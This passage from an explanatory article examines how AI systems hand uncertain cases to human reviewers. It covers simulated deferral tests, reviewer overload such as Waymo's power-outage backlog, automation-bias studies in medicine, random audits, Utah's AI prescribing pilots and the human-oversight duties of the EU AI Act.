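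Pearson tested both on artificial bank-account applications that a first model had flagged as suspicious. Random noise altered 20% of the test records, and 40% of all records went to five simulated reviewers. The table gives the cost of errors per 100 records, where a missed fraud costs 1 and a false alarm costs 0.056:

| Noise in the altered records | Random choice | Learned deferral | Handing over unfamiliar records only | Switching | Gradual change |
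|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.70 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.18 | 5.17 |
| Medium | 6.04 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| High | 6.08 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 4.83 | 5.48 |

Switching did best under medium and high noise. Its cost was lowest under high noise, probably because heavily altered records are the easiest to recognise. The gradual method did worse there because it could still leave some unfamiliar records to the model.

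Pearson compared the two simpler rules, learned deferral and handing over only unfamiliar records, in 500 test settings. Which rule did better depended on how much the data had changed. When the changes were mild and at least 40% of records went to reviewers, learned deferral did better about 94% of the time. Under medium and high noise, handing over only unfamiliar records did better about 78% of the time.

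Random noise is an easy kind of change for these methods to detect. Fraudsters who adopt a new tactic may still submit ordinary-looking applications, which a measure of unfamiliarity would miss. The costs also depend on the simulated reviewers, whose chances of error came from a formula rather than from measurements of how well people judge altered records.

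## What happens when a case is handed to a person?

The reviewers in Pearson's tests were formulas, so the tests don't show what happens when real reviewers fall behind or react to a request for help.

### When many cases become uncertain at once

Suppose a model reads 10,000 scans a day and sends 2% of them to people for review. At five minutes each, those 200 reviews take about 17 hours, which three people can manage in a day. A new scanner then raises the share to 15%, and the 1,500 reviews take 125 hours. Three people working eight hours each can review only 288, leaving more than 1,200 scans unreviewed at the end of the day.

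Chance alone wouldn't cause such a jump. If each scan independently had a 2% chance of deferral, the daily number of deferrals would have a standard deviation of 14 and would rarely exceed 240. But a new scanner makes thousands of scans unfamiliar to the model on the same morning, and the better the model detects this, the longer the queue gets. The hospital could raise the threshold until only 288 scans are deferred, but it would then rely on the model for about 1,200 scans that the old threshold would have sent to a person.

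Waymo's driverless taxis caused a surge like this on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for remote confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and had its cars pull over so it could return them to their depots in waves.

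Waymo didn't say how many requests there were or how long the cars waited, so it's hard to tell how far short its staffing fell. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks, so the outage that triggered the requests may also have made them harder to answer.

A car waiting for help from remote staff blocks the road, whereas a scan can wait in a queue without affecting other scans. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

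Waymo's remedy is to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce requests, but it also removes some human checks in conditions that are still unusual. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

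### How people decide deferred cases

Many tests of deferral reuse answers that people gave without any AI involved, on the assumption that they would answer the same way if a model had passed them the case. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, checked this assumption with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. They recruited 198 people online, and each person looked at 80 photographs that an ensemble had deferred and said whether each one showed an animal. The photographs were chosen so that the ensemble's own answer was right for half of them.

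People's accuracy depended on the message shown with each photograph. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when the message said only that the model had deferred. The team suspects that people concentrated harder when they expected a difficult picture, but didn't measure how long people took. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7.

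People also struggled with the photographs the model got wrong, which are the ones where a reviewer is most needed. Without seeing the model's prediction, they correctly classified 66.3% of the photographs it had got right and 50.5% of those it had got wrong, where guessing would score 50%.

Past records would have made people look much more accurate, because individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the time across all the photographs. In the previous section's cost example, the reviewer had a 5% chance of error, so the clinic handed over cases where the model's chance of error was above 10%. With a reviewer who is wrong 42% of the time, as people were here with no message, that threshold would be 47%. The exact figures depend on the unusual mix of photographs and on the participants, who weren't wildlife experts. Two experts also did better on the same test when they knew the model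 had deferred.

A larger study of clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), found a less welcome effect. In it, 259 hospital clinicians reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians decided three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six, about half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all the model's predictions. The others saw "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead them.

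The table covers only the conditions for which the second group's predictions were withheld:

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Predictions shown, mostly wrong | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the bad predictions prevented the extra needless treatments but not the extra missed ones. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not. For acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment may well do more harm than a needless one.

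Inaccurate flags can't explain this result. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. No uncertainty score in this report is that precise. The clinicians had also confirmed in advance that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. They may still have read it as "no diagnosis", or the conditions with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily.

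Experience with decision-support tools might help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one, but by only 2 points among those who had. However, the experienced group was small and included more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so experience may not explain the difference.

The two experiments are compatible. Bondi and colleagues withheld the only prediction, while the clinicians in the other experiment saw some predictions for a patient but not others. A hospital would need to test its own messages on its own staff, because results from one layout may not carry over to another.

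People don't always make the same mistakes as a model. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested an AI on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. In 86 instances, at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76 of them. Most of the AI's errors in those instances were missed fractures. But this count leaves out every case where the radiologists made the same mistake as the AI, so it overstates how well they would do on the AI's errors in general.

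### Trusting an answer that has no warning

In many workplaces, a person sees all the model's answers, and some carry a flag as an extra warning. The risk is that people stop checking unflagged answers. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly:

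| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Because the AI was simulated, these figures show how people respond to advice, not how often a real product would mislead them. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found the same pattern for less experienced readers. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, in brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 scans as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable with or without it.

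Reviewers can be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second radiologist checked a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

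The same paper describes a trial in which an AI replaced the second radiologist. This halved the number of independent readings, but 38% more cases went to arbitration, where radiologists settle disagreements. A hospital that counts only the readings it saves would overestimate how much time the AI frees up.

### Confident mistakes and random audits

A mistake made with high confidence never enters the review queue. Suppose the model handles 9,800 scans a day without review and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 196 mistakes. A change in the patients then raises the error rate to 8%, or 784 mistakes a day, without affecting the model's confidence. Reviewers still receive 200 scans a day, and their workload and results look the same as before.

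Random checks of the other scans can reveal the change, as in the earlier example of a new grading scale. Checking 100 scans a day would usually catch a change this large within a day, but it increases the reviewing work by half. The checks also have to continue during a surge, when the temptation to drop them is greatest.

An audit's reliability depends on the people who do it. The mammogram experiment suggests that auditors should record their own answers before they see the model's. If people and the model tend to make the same mistakes, as they did with the wildlife photographs, a single auditor will miss many of them. Later evidence, such as a biopsy or the course of the illness, is a better check where it exists.

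### Prescribing by AI in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. The app uses the patient's medical history and photographs of their face, and can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

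The pilot also has human checks that don't depend on the app's own judgement. As Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes them, there are three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the app issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. These reviews take place daily, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).
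3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

Because the early stages cover every patient, they can catch a mistake that the app made with full confidence, though they are better at finding common mistakes than rare ones. If the app gets 1 patient in 100 wrong, there is a 63% chance that the first 100 patients include at least one such mistake, and a 99% chance that the first 500 do. For a mistake that affects 1 patient in 1,000, the chance is 39% after 500 patients.

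The weekly sample also has to reveal later changes, such as a new phone camera that alters how skin colour appears in photos. If the app issues 200 prescriptions in a week, two of them are wrong and the physician checks 20, the sample has about a 19% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones.

An older Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. Physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10% of later ones, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting each class separately is sensible because good results with blood-pressure drugs are weak evidence of good results with antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician's review at any time. This lets people outside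 the company question an answer even when the system is confident in it.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from a small sample in the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The system would therefore have renewed a prescription against the physician's judgement in about 6 or 7 of every 100 cases.

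The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. Nolla also says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, and its chief medical adviser is on the team overseeing the pilot. These checks don't rely on the model's confidence, but they aren't independent of the company that sells it. Nolla has a financial reason to look for mistakes, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids it to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service.

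### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's text, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) reproduces with proposed amendments, says that the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
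- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene or stop the system.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, it is 2 August 2028.

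Article 14 doesn't require uncertainty reporting. A provider could use an uncertainty score to help people notice anomalies or interpret an output, but the article sets no standard for how well such a score must work. It also doesn't limit how many cases one person may oversee. Article 26 is more relevant to an overfull queue, because it requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.
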